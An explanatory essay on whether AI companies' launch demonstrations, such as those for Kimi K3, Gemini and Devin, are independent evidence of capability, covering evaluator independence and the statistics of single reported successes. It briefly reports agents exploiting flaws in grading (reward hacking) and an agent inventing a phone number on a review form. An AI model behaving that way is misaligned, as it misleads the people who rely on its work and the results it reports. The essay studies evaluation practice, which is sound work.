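# Do AI Companies' Own Demonstrations Count as Independent Evidence of What Their Models Can Do?

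## What a model launch demonstration is

A launch demonstration is one task, or a few, that an AI company shows its new model completing when it announces the model. The company usually picks the task, runs it, judges the result and decides whether to publish it. Customers, investors and officials read these demonstrations as signs of what the model can do, and on launch day they often have little other evidence. How much they should trust a demonstration depends on what it consists of, and one launch in the summer of 2026 included nearly every kind.

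On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3. Moonshot was already known, and Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American coding startup, had used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), contained a long table of test scores and about ten demonstrations.

The most test-like of these demonstrations concerned GPU kernels, small programs that perform single operations, such as multiplying matrices, on the chips that run AI. Several models each got an identical isolated computer and up to 24 hours to work on four kernel-tuning tasks. Moonshot AI reported that K3 roughly matched Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and clearly beat three other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A third party ran Fable 5's attempts. K3 may have had some advantage, because some of the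 tasks came from components of its own design and an early version of it did most of the team's kernel work late in development.

The others are single showpieces. K3 built MiniTriton, a compiler that translates GPU programs into instructions the chip can run. In one 48-hour run, it designed a small chip, which Tom's Hardware rightly described as simulated. It reproduced a known set of astrophysics results in about two hours, which Moonshot estimated would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It also edited its own teaser video from 56 source clips, choosing the shots and matching the cuts to the beat of the music. Moonshot estimated that this would take an experienced human editor one to two working days.

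Other demonstrations included a browser game with a rider exploring an open landscape, an animated explainer of K3's architecture, and a consulting-style report on the fusion industry. K3 also produced an interactive history of 42 years of specialised AI chips, using more than 120 rounds of revision and about 2,800 web searches and page fetches. More than 20 subagents (helper agents, each doing part of the job) worked at the same time on an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events.

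### Models, agents and tests

A model here means a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text, and often images, to continue whatever input it receives. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights, of which K3 has 2.8 trillion. On its own, a model only produces output for someone else to use. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line.

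The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness, or scaffold. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This loop can go on for days. The harness also supplies the instructions, the memory and often the tests the agent uses to check its work. The choice of harness matters a good deal. Moonshot AI warned users that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

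"K3 designed a chip" leaves out the conditions. K3 had a particular harness, particular design tools, 48 hours and some human preparation, and it might have failed with a different mix. A capability is therefore what a model can do under stated conditions, including its tools, its budget and the human help it gets. The success rate is how often the model succeeds under those conditions, and it can be low even when the model has the capability.

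A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so different models' scores can be compared. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real problems that people reported in open-source software projects, and an agent's score is the share it fixes, so each failure lowers the score. A demonstration normally shows a success without revealing how many attempts were made or how many other tasks were tried, so the reader can't calculate a success rate.

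"Evaluation" is a broader term for any test set up to answer a question about a model. A careful evaluator settles the tasks, conditions and grading before seeing the results. The test may be a benchmark, or it may involve giving an agent one long job and having experts read everything it did. In practice, an evaluation may be published even if the model does badly, unlike a demonstration. Moonshot's kernel comparison falls between the two because it tested rival models under equal conditions on more than one task, but the company chose the tasks and reported the results.

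Outsiders publish demonstrations too. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) had K3's successor write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, once at each of the model's three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot did not choose the task, which is an advantage, but the demonstration covers only one drawing task.

Developers often collect their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how the developer tested it, its limitations and the risks the tests found. A model card is usually shorter and often appears beside the weights on a download site. Moonshot AI's model card for K3, *Kimi K3*, includes "Long-Horizon Coding" among the model's key features, with examples ranging from kernel optimization and compiler development to "even chip design". The chip design example is based on one 48-hour run, and Moonshot's launch post had introduced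 the resulting chip as "an early proof of concept".

### Three claims in one sentence

That shift is easy to make because a sentence like "K3 designed a chip" contains several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. *The artifact claim*: the thing that came out of the run (the compiler, the chip layout, the video) works.
2. *The process claim*: the model made it in the way the company described, with the stated tools, in the stated time and with no more human help than stated.
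3. *The repeatability claim*: the model can do this kind of task again, for other people and on other examples.

Outsiders can check an artifact if the company shares it. They can test the compiler by compiling programs with it and seeing whether those programs run, and they can check a teaser video just by watching it.

The process is harder to check, because outsiders hear of it only after it is over, and the company holds the run log, the full record of what the agent did and what people told it. Without the log, even honest descriptions leave gaps. Moonshot AI wrote that K3 took the teaser video through "multiple rounds of revision", which could mean that K3 noticed its own bad cuts or that a person repeatedly asked for changes. For the browser game, Moonshot first said that K3 created the rider and horse with a 3D generation tool, then listed animated cowboy and horse models among the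 "external assets used". These may be the same models described in two ways, but a reader can't tell how much of what is on the screen came from K3.

A company can also change the description later. Moonshot AI revised its announcement to replace the name of the Nvidia chip in the kernel test, the H200, with the name of its chip family, and to add footnotes about how it had run several benchmarks. The footnotes are an improvement and the chip's name is a small matter, but the company was able to edit the main public record of those runs because that record was its own post.

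Most readers of a launch demonstration want to know whether the model can repeat the result. Moonshot AI concluded that MiniTriton's results "demonstrate that Kimi K3 can build a coherent end-to-end compiler". If the artifact and process claims hold, this is true in the weak sense that K3 did so once. Someone considering paying for K3 wants to know whether it would build the compiler they need.

### Gemini and Devin

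Two earlier showcases got into trouble, and the trouble was of different kinds.

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seems to watch a person's hands and talk with them aloud in real time. It follows a ball under moving cups, works out what a rubber duck is made of and invents a game to play on a world map. Google later confirmed that it had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage, as the BBC reported in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google told Gemini in text that the duck squeaked when squeezed, rather than playing it the sound.

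Google had published the real prompts on the same day as the video. Chen (2023) went through them one by one in *How it's Made*, a post for developers. For the cup trick, the Google team numbered the cups in writing and showed Gemini two swaps with the correct answers before asking for the result of a third. Chen added that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right". The prompt for the map game contained the rules, an example of a wrong guess and an example of a right one, so Gemini had not invented the game.

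Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference a few days later. "The video is completely real," she said, as Robison reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023), and so were all the prompts and responses, apart from some shortening. Her defence is fair as to the outputs, since Gemini did produce them, but it doesn't address the process, which was what had impressed people. Picking out the relevant moment in a live scene is much harder than responding to a preselected frame with a typed hint. An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how, and how fast, Gemini responded to voice and video. Google agreed to unlist the video, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), and the watchdog closed the matter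 without ruling on the merits. The video could still be viewed next to Chen's explanation.

The other case is Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) announced it on 12 March 2024 with a set of short videos. One showed Devin working on a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Cognition wrote that it had tried giving Devin real jobs there "and it could do those too!"

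The client in that job wanted detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which left out the part about instructions, and told it to figure it out. Devin wrote code and produced a report. It also fixed an error in a file it had created itself, which looked impressive until critics noticed that the file was not in the client's repository. Carl Brown, a software developer who critiqued the video, did the job the client had asked for in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed, as ITPro reported in *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*.

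Devin did produce something that ran, and viewers who paused the video often enough could see part of the process. But this was weak support for the claim that "it can do Upwork jobs". Researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks over a month, and it succeeded at three, according to ITPro. Some small jobs went well, including moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. On harder ones, Devin could spend days on approaches that led nowhere or keep attempting things that were impossible.

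In the same post as the videos, Cognition published a much better guide to what Devin could do. Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in a random quarter of SWE-bench, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. That was a large advance for March 2024, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. Answer.AI's 15% success rate is close to Cognition's figure. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and Answer.AI tried only twenty, but anyone who had relied on the benchmark result instead of the videos would have been less surprised by Answer.AI's findings.

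### What is in dispute now

Agents have improved a lot since then. By late 2026 the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is plausible that an agent could write a working compiler without a trick. Outsiders can also use some of the models themselves. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that, after the launch, Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run agents. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, which is impractical at home, but anyone can rent access to it.

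This has changed what critics dispute. They checked the Gemini and Devin videos frame by frame for discrepancies with the facts. A company with a strong agent has much less need to stage anything. It can let the agent try several impressive tasks and publish the ones that went well, and the whole announcement can be true. The dispute is then over what a real success shows: how many tries it took, what people did to help, and whether the agent could do a task that someone else picked.

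Moonshot announced a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and had released its weights by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned from text, so the July demonstrations show an earlier and probably weaker model. The launch took the same form as K3's. The main demonstration in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is a simulated human body with 402 muscle components, for which the model built and refined a walking controller. At first the figure collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked continuously for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot described this as an internal test and counted 420 "independent reviews" during the work.

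## What makes evidence independent

"Independent evidence" can mean two things. In the institutional sense, evidence is independent if the person who tests the model has no stake in the result. In the statistical sense, two reports are independent if, given the truth, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely.

A source can have no stake in a result and still share another source's mistakes, or have a stake and not share them. A newspaper that owns no part of Moonshot can copy a mistake from Moonshot's launch post. Two rival AI companies that each test K3 on their own tasks both have a stake in the result, but they have little reason to make the same mistake.

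### Counting reports

A report is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a vendor announces that its model has built a working compiler, and that it would announce this 90% of the time if the compiler worked and 30% of the time if it didn't (the numbers are made up). The announcement is three times as likely if the compiler works, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by three. A reader who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. If four more equally informative reports arrived, and all five were independent of one another, the odds would rise to 243 to 1.

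Now suppose instead that five news stories repeat the vendor's post. Once the post is up, the stories will appear whether or not the compiler works, so each multiplies the odds by 1, and the reader should stay at 75%. The post and the five stories count as one piece of evidence, even though the journalists have no stake in the vendor.

A simple test of independence is whether a story would have come out differently if the vendor's post had been wrong. Carl Brown's critique of the Devin video passes because he did the freelance job himself, but a write-up of a launch post would repeat the vendor's errors.

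The dispute over outside evaluators in autumn 2026 is a real example. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported, based on two unnamed people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. BNN Bloomberg ran the story, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) retold it for The Next Web on the same day. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cited it as a sign that such evaluations were already losing their independence. All four accounts rely on the same two people.

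The companies' replies added some evidence. Anthropic had a reason to deny the story but confirmed part of it. According to Stan, the company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports from new firms.

Many reports fall somewhere between a copy of an earlier result and a fresh test. Suppose an outsider checks a vendor's compiler with the vendor's own test suite. Vendor and outsider would each wrongly pass a broken compiler 10% of the time, and 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a bug in the suite. If they used separate suites with unrelated bugs, both would pass a broken compiler only 1% of the time. With the shared suite, both pass it about 8% of the time. If a working compiler always passes, one passed test multiplies the odds that the compiler works by 10, two independent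 passes multiply them by 100, and two passes on the shared suite multiply them by about 12. The outsider's test therefore adds very little, even though the outsider is honest and has no stake in the result.

### Six questions about a test

"No stake in the result" is hard to apply to a whole test, because different people may do different parts of it. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading AI companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Six questions cover most of these points.

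1. *Who chose the task?* A company can pick one that its model is good at.
2. *Who ran it?* Whoever runs the test settles the harness, the budget and the number of retries. They also decide how much effort goes into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance.
3. *Who graded it?* Many demonstrations have no fixed pass mark, so someone has to decide whether the result is good.
4. *Who paid?* A tester who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient.
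5. *Who had the test material beforehand?* A developer with the questions can train on them, or tune its model to suit them.
6. *Who could stop publication?* If the company can block bad results, good ones mean less.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a precedent for the worry about payment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a common fund and have no say in who evaluates them. They also say evaluators shouldn't earn more for finding more failures, since that would give them a stake in the opposite result.

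Current practice falls short of full independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. A month earlier, Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the team doing the evaluations may still worry about losing the client.

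The table below applies the six questions to six cases. Two concern FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. The last is a test from *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, in which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

| Case | Chose the task | Ran it | Graded it | Paid | Had the material beforehand | Could stop publication |
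|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3's chip design | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Claude Fable 5 in K3's kernel test | Moonshot | Unnamed third party | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| K3 on SWE Marathon, a software benchmark | The benchmark's makers, though Moonshot chose to include it | Moonshot | Moonshot, mostly with the official checks | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot |
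| OpenAI's model o3 on FrontierMath | Epoch AI and mathematicians, for OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with solutions | OpenAI |
| Epoch AI's planned test on 50 FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI and mathematicians, for OpenAI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | OpenAI, for the problems | OpenAI, without solutions | Epoch AI |
| iPhone app test by Kapoor and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers and Apple's reviewers | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |

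Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can undo five good ones. For example, if the company can withhold the report, it hardly matters how carefully outsiders chose, ran and graded the test.

Even with good answers to all six questions, the model tested may not be the model on sale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one released to the public, so the leaderboard result, though real, did not apply to the public version.

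### Cases in between

A vendor that runs a public benchmark gives up much of its control over the test, because outsiders wrote the tasks and scoring rules, but it keeps some. According to the footnotes to K3's launch post, Moonshot AI ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, on most of the coding benchmarks. For SWE Marathon, it recalibrated the GPU tasks' performance thresholds for a different chip and left the correctness checks unchanged. Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of that benchmark's tasks, so another model may have answered in its place, and Moonshot warned that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot's choices were reasonable and it disclosed them, but it made them while comparing its own model with its rivals'.

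The same table in the launch post includes some scores from Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm. These scores are as good as Artificial Analysis's work, and Moonshot's reprinting them doesn't change that. But Moonshot chose which outside scores to reprint.

The kernel test sounds more independent than the benchmarks, because a third party ran Fable 5. But Moonshot AI did not name the third party or say who chose it, who paid it or how hard it tried to get good results, all of which would have taken only a sentence or two. If Moonshot hired the firm, the firm had a mild incentive to put in less effort, since Moonshot gains when a rival does badly. However, Fable 5 roughly matched K3, which is not the result that a firm eager to please Moonshot would have delivered.

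An evaluator who gets early access under a confidentiality agreement may do excellent work and still need the company's permission to share it, so the terms of the agreement matter a great deal. In one encouraging case, Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so that METR could review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote in the summary of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Whatever the terms were, they allowed METR to publish a finding unfavorable to Anthropic, which is better evidence of METR's independence than a promise would be.

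Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days, according to Reuters. The companies' concern about trade secrets is real, but Reuters also reported that the secrets can overlap with the information that matters for judging a model's risks. OpenAI told Reuters that it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Being able to disclose cuts is valuable because readers can allow for a cut they know about, whereas they won't know that a report existed if a company blocks it entirely.

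OpenAI began a trial of this kind in November with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Before it started, Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which set out what its staff would examine during six weeks at OpenAI and what it expected to publish. This was sensible because people will notice if the report never appears.

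An outsider may also rerun code that the vendor has released. The outsider has no stake in the result, but the rerun tests only the artifact claim, not the process or repeatability claims. If the outsider also uses the vendor's tests, the two results share any errors in those tests, as in the compiler example. Test programs that the vendor has never seen would add much more. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that releasing run logs lets outsiders check the analysis and do their own, but doesn't make a long agent run easier to repeat.

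### FrontierMath

FrontierMath looked independent to outsiders. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and professional mathematicians had written the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025.

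According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch accepted much of the blame, because its contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

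In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A commenter on the post urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Epoch also pointed to a "separate, unseen holdout set", meaning problems kept back for testing. It later said it was still finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would see these problems but not their solutions.

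o3's score was a self-report on a test that outsiders had written. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as writing that having the dataset had allowed OpenAI to evaluate o3 in-house and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% claim. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was wrong. Epoch's planned test on the 50 problems would be a real improvement, because Epoch would run it, grade it and be free to publish the result. It would not be perfect, since a company that has the problems can hire its own mathematicians to solve them.

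### The argument from interest

Some people conclude from episodes like this that a vendor's report about its own model is worthless. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The vendor gains if people believe that its model is capable.
2. Someone who gains from a belief will encourage it whether or not it is true.
3. A report that would appear whether or not it was true is not evidence.
4. So the vendor's report is not evidence.

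The first premise is true, and the third repeats the point about copied news stories. The second is the problem, because the argument works only if the vendor is just as likely to announce a false success as a real one. An interest in the result does make false announcements more likely. In the compiler example, it might raise the chance of one from 30% to 50% or 60%. The report would then be weaker evidence, but it would count for nothing only if that chance reached 90%.

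Several things limit how much a company can exaggerate in a demonstration. It can't release a working compiler that it doesn't have. It also risks being found out after the launch. Moonshot AI promised in its launch post to release K3's weights within eleven days, and people could already pay to use the model. If K3 had been hopeless at coding, thousands of programmers would have found out that week. Strangers were also quick to go through Google's and Cognition's videos frame by frame.

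This deterrent works well for claims that outsiders can check by trying the model or inspecting the artifact, but badly for claims about the process, such as how often an engineer stepped in.

The argument would also rule out nearly everyone's evidence, because nearly everyone has some interest. Evaluators want contracts and journalists want scoops. Kalkar and colleagues include people from the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, so they are not neutral about whether more independent evaluation is needed, but their argument about the credit rating agencies is still good.

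If a speaker's interest in a claim lowers its weight, a claim that goes against that interest deserves more weight than usual. Moonshot AI wrote that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall, and that it may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when instructions are unclear. Moonshot had nothing obvious to gain by making up the second admission. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than its own arrangement with Accenture. A company that criticises a system in which it pays its own evaluator is probably sincere.

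Some admissions hurt a company less than they seem to. A company that says K3 trails two rivals is also claiming that the model ranks third in the world. Companies also know that a few modest admissions can make readers less suspicious of their other claims.

### Omission and framing

The best reply to this defence of vendors is that they can mislead without saying anything false. Fear of exposure deters false statements because critics can show that they are false. But critics can't identify an omission until they learn the missing fact, which often only the company knows.

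FrontierMath fits this reply well. OpenAI could announce o3's score truthfully without mentioning that it owned the problems, and outsiders could not have discovered who paid for the benchmark by rerunning o3. The funding stayed undisclosed until OpenAI allowed its disclosure. The consequences were also mild, at least for the business relationship, since Epoch AI reported in the same statement that OpenAI had commissioned more and harder problems.

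Framing can also mislead, even when the statements are true. Google defended its Gemini video by saying the outputs were real, and they were. "A third party ran it" is true of Fable 5's kernel results, but it suggests an independence that no outsider can confirm. Leaving out failed attempts can also mislead.

A reader can give fair weight to what a vendor literally states, especially when outsiders will soon be able to check it, but should give much less weight to what the statement only suggests.

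### What outside testers add

In an outside evaluation, someone other than the company decides what goes into the report. The problem of omission suggests that this is a better argument for outside evaluation than the usual one, that companies may cheat. In the iPhone app test, the agent did get its app into the App Store, and a company's marketing department could have truthfully reported only that. Kapoor and colleagues also reported that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form and that the app had a sound switch that did nothing. They counted five human interventions and blamed the agent for one of them.

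Outsiders may also look in different places. Kapoor and colleagues write that independent evaluations often find problems that companies' internal teams miss, because those teams concentrate on threats they already know about. They don't give a measured rate, but this is what one would expect. The benefit comes from statistical independence and would exist even if every internal team were honest. They also found that write-ups of long agent runs often come only from the people who ran them, with little outside verification.

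Outside testers first need access, however. An evaluation that covers only what a developer chooses to show amounts to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from a study for the state of Virginia. They want evaluators to be able to report "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't pass a test by withholding information.

Qualified people with no ties at all are also hard to find. Many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that others on the team disclose what they have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable, and favours disclosing and managing conflicts. This seems right for now, because a former employee with no shares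 is a much smaller problem than a current supplier who hopes to renew a contract.

Disclosure does less to address shared habits of thought. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, and they relay a warning that the two groups could form an ideological "monoculture". Ten evaluators with no financial conflicts of interest could then overlook the same thing for the same reason, and their reports would provide far less evidence than ten independent ones. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations ask companies to admit several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let the evaluators say publicly where their conclusions differ.

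## What one reported success supports

Defenders of demonstrations argue that if a model has done a task, it is capable of doing it. Kapoor and colleagues give the best version of this argument in defending what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent does a long, realistic job once or a few times and people read the logs closely. They include vendors' own experiments in this category, as long as the vendor documents the agent's role systematically and in public.

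### The upper-bound argument

An agent's upper bound is the most it can do with enough resources and someone to clear incidental obstacles. A single success shows that the upper bound is at least that high, but estimating the agent's average performance takes many attempts.

For practical reasons, benchmarks can miss the upper limit of what a model can do. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks has a small budget for each, and nobody can watch every run. An agent that could do the job may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep bots out) or reaches a limit on how many requests it can send, and the benchmark counts this as an ordinary failure. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their App Store test, and Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having agents write a compiler, amounts nobody could afford for each of hundreds of tasks.

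The upper bound of what agents can do matters because abilities they show only under favourable conditions today may soon be common. A government that waits for a high average success rate will have less time to prepare.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses *p* for the probability that a model solves a given problem on a given attempt. One success proves only that *p* is above zero, though no number of failures can prove that it is zero. One genuine case of a model writing a working compiler would therefore refute the claim that no model could write one.

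### What the argument needs

Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. The result is real.
2. The model produced it.
3. The company has stated the conditions.
4. So the model can do this task under these conditions.

The first premise needs a check that a bad result would fail. Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that software maintainers would have rejected many of the agent-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They also found that agents running without supervision often exploit flaws in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. A model can also pass by luck. A guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is almost no evidence of ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) points out that a model is very unlikely to guess FrontierMath answers, because they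 are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Luck also can't plausibly explain a working compiler.

Mathematics has the clearest checks. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its checker compiles the proof where the model can't interfere, confirms that it proves exactly the original statement, and rejects any assumption the model has added.

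For the second premise, a reader needs the run log, including every intervention, and some reason to think that the model didn't copy the solution. An agent with internet access may find a finished version of what it was asked to make, and a model may have seen one in training. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against both by using unsolved problems and cutting off the internet. Most showpieces can't rule out copying this way, since a model asked to write a compiler, for example, was probably trained on the source code of several.

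If the company leaves out the conditions, its report supports only the conclusion that the model can do the task under some conditions. That is true of almost any tool, since the conditions could include a person doing most of the task.

### One success in one attempt

Even if all three premises hold, a customer will still want to know the model's success rate, and can infer very little about it from one success. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

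The interval contains every success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. The standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, excludes a low rate if a model with that rate would do this well less than 2.5% of the time. With one attempt, a model's chance of doing this well is just its success rate, so the lower limit is 2.5%. One success is therefore compatible with a model that fails 39 times out of 40. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the method always achieves its stated coverage but is conservative, meaning its intervals tend to be too wide. A less cautious, one-sided version would put the lower limit at 5%, which is hardly more useful.

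For one success in one attempt, the formula in most introductory textbooks, which relies on the bell curve, gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using this formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The lower limit on the success rate rises quickly with more successes if there are no failures. It is 40% after four successes in four attempts, 54% after six in six and 83% after twenty in twenty.

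An unreliable model will also succeed eventually if someone keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, which researchers call pass@*k*, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a task succeeds 5% of the time, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Rates this low do occur on hard problems. Naskręcki, who contributed a problem to FrontierMath's hardest tier, describes eleven attempts at it by a model under identical conditions, one of which produced the right answer. The model could solve the problem, but a single attempt would probably have given a wrong answer.

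Running each model once is also a poor way to compare two models. If one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, a single run of each produces a tie 48% of the time and puts the worse one ahead 16% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since results can vary more between runs of one agent than between agents.

### Attempts that nobody counted

Suppose the company has made only one attempt so far, which it announced in advance and reported as a success. A reader wants to know whether the model is reliable and succeeds at the task 80% of the time, or unreliable and succeeds 5% of the time. A success is 16 times as likely if the model is reliable (80% divided by 5%), so a reader who started at even odds should now be 94% sure that it is.

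If the company instead makes 20 attempts in private and shows the best one, a reliable model is almost certain to produce at least one success, but an unreliable model will also do so 64% of the time. A success is now only about 1.6 times as likely from a reliable model as from an unreliable one, and the same reader should be 61% sure that the model is reliable.

| Attempts behind one published success | Chance of a success, reliable model | Chance of a success, unreliable model | Odds in favour of reliable |
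|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 7 to 1 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |

Usually the company doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the reader has to average over the possible numbers. A reader who thinks there was a 90% chance of one attempt and a 10% chance of twenty should use odds of 7.5 to 1. A fairly mild suspicion of repeated attempts therefore cuts the strength of the evidence by more than half. If the two are equally likely, the odds are 2.6 to 1.

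Knowing the number of attempts can reverse the conclusion a reader draws from one reported success. If the company had said that the model succeeded once in 20 attempts, the reader could be almost certain that the model was unreliable. A company whose model succeeded 16 times out of 20 would have good reason to report it, so omitting the number of attempts is weak evidence of a low success rate.

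An expensive run is less likely than a quick drawing to be the best of 20 attempts, since a company is unlikely to repeat a 48-hour job 20 times for a blog post. The company could still have chosen the run from several attempts, because staff can stop a bad run after an hour, and a company that sells computing by the hour gets its own cheaply.

A company can also try 20 different tasks once each. If the 80% and 5% are success rates across tasks of a given kind, the arithmetic is the same, but rerunning the demonstration no longer fixes the problem. A model might always succeed at one task in twenty and always fail at the other nineteen. The company could find the one that works and repeat it live as often as it likes, but the model would probably still fail at a customer's different task.

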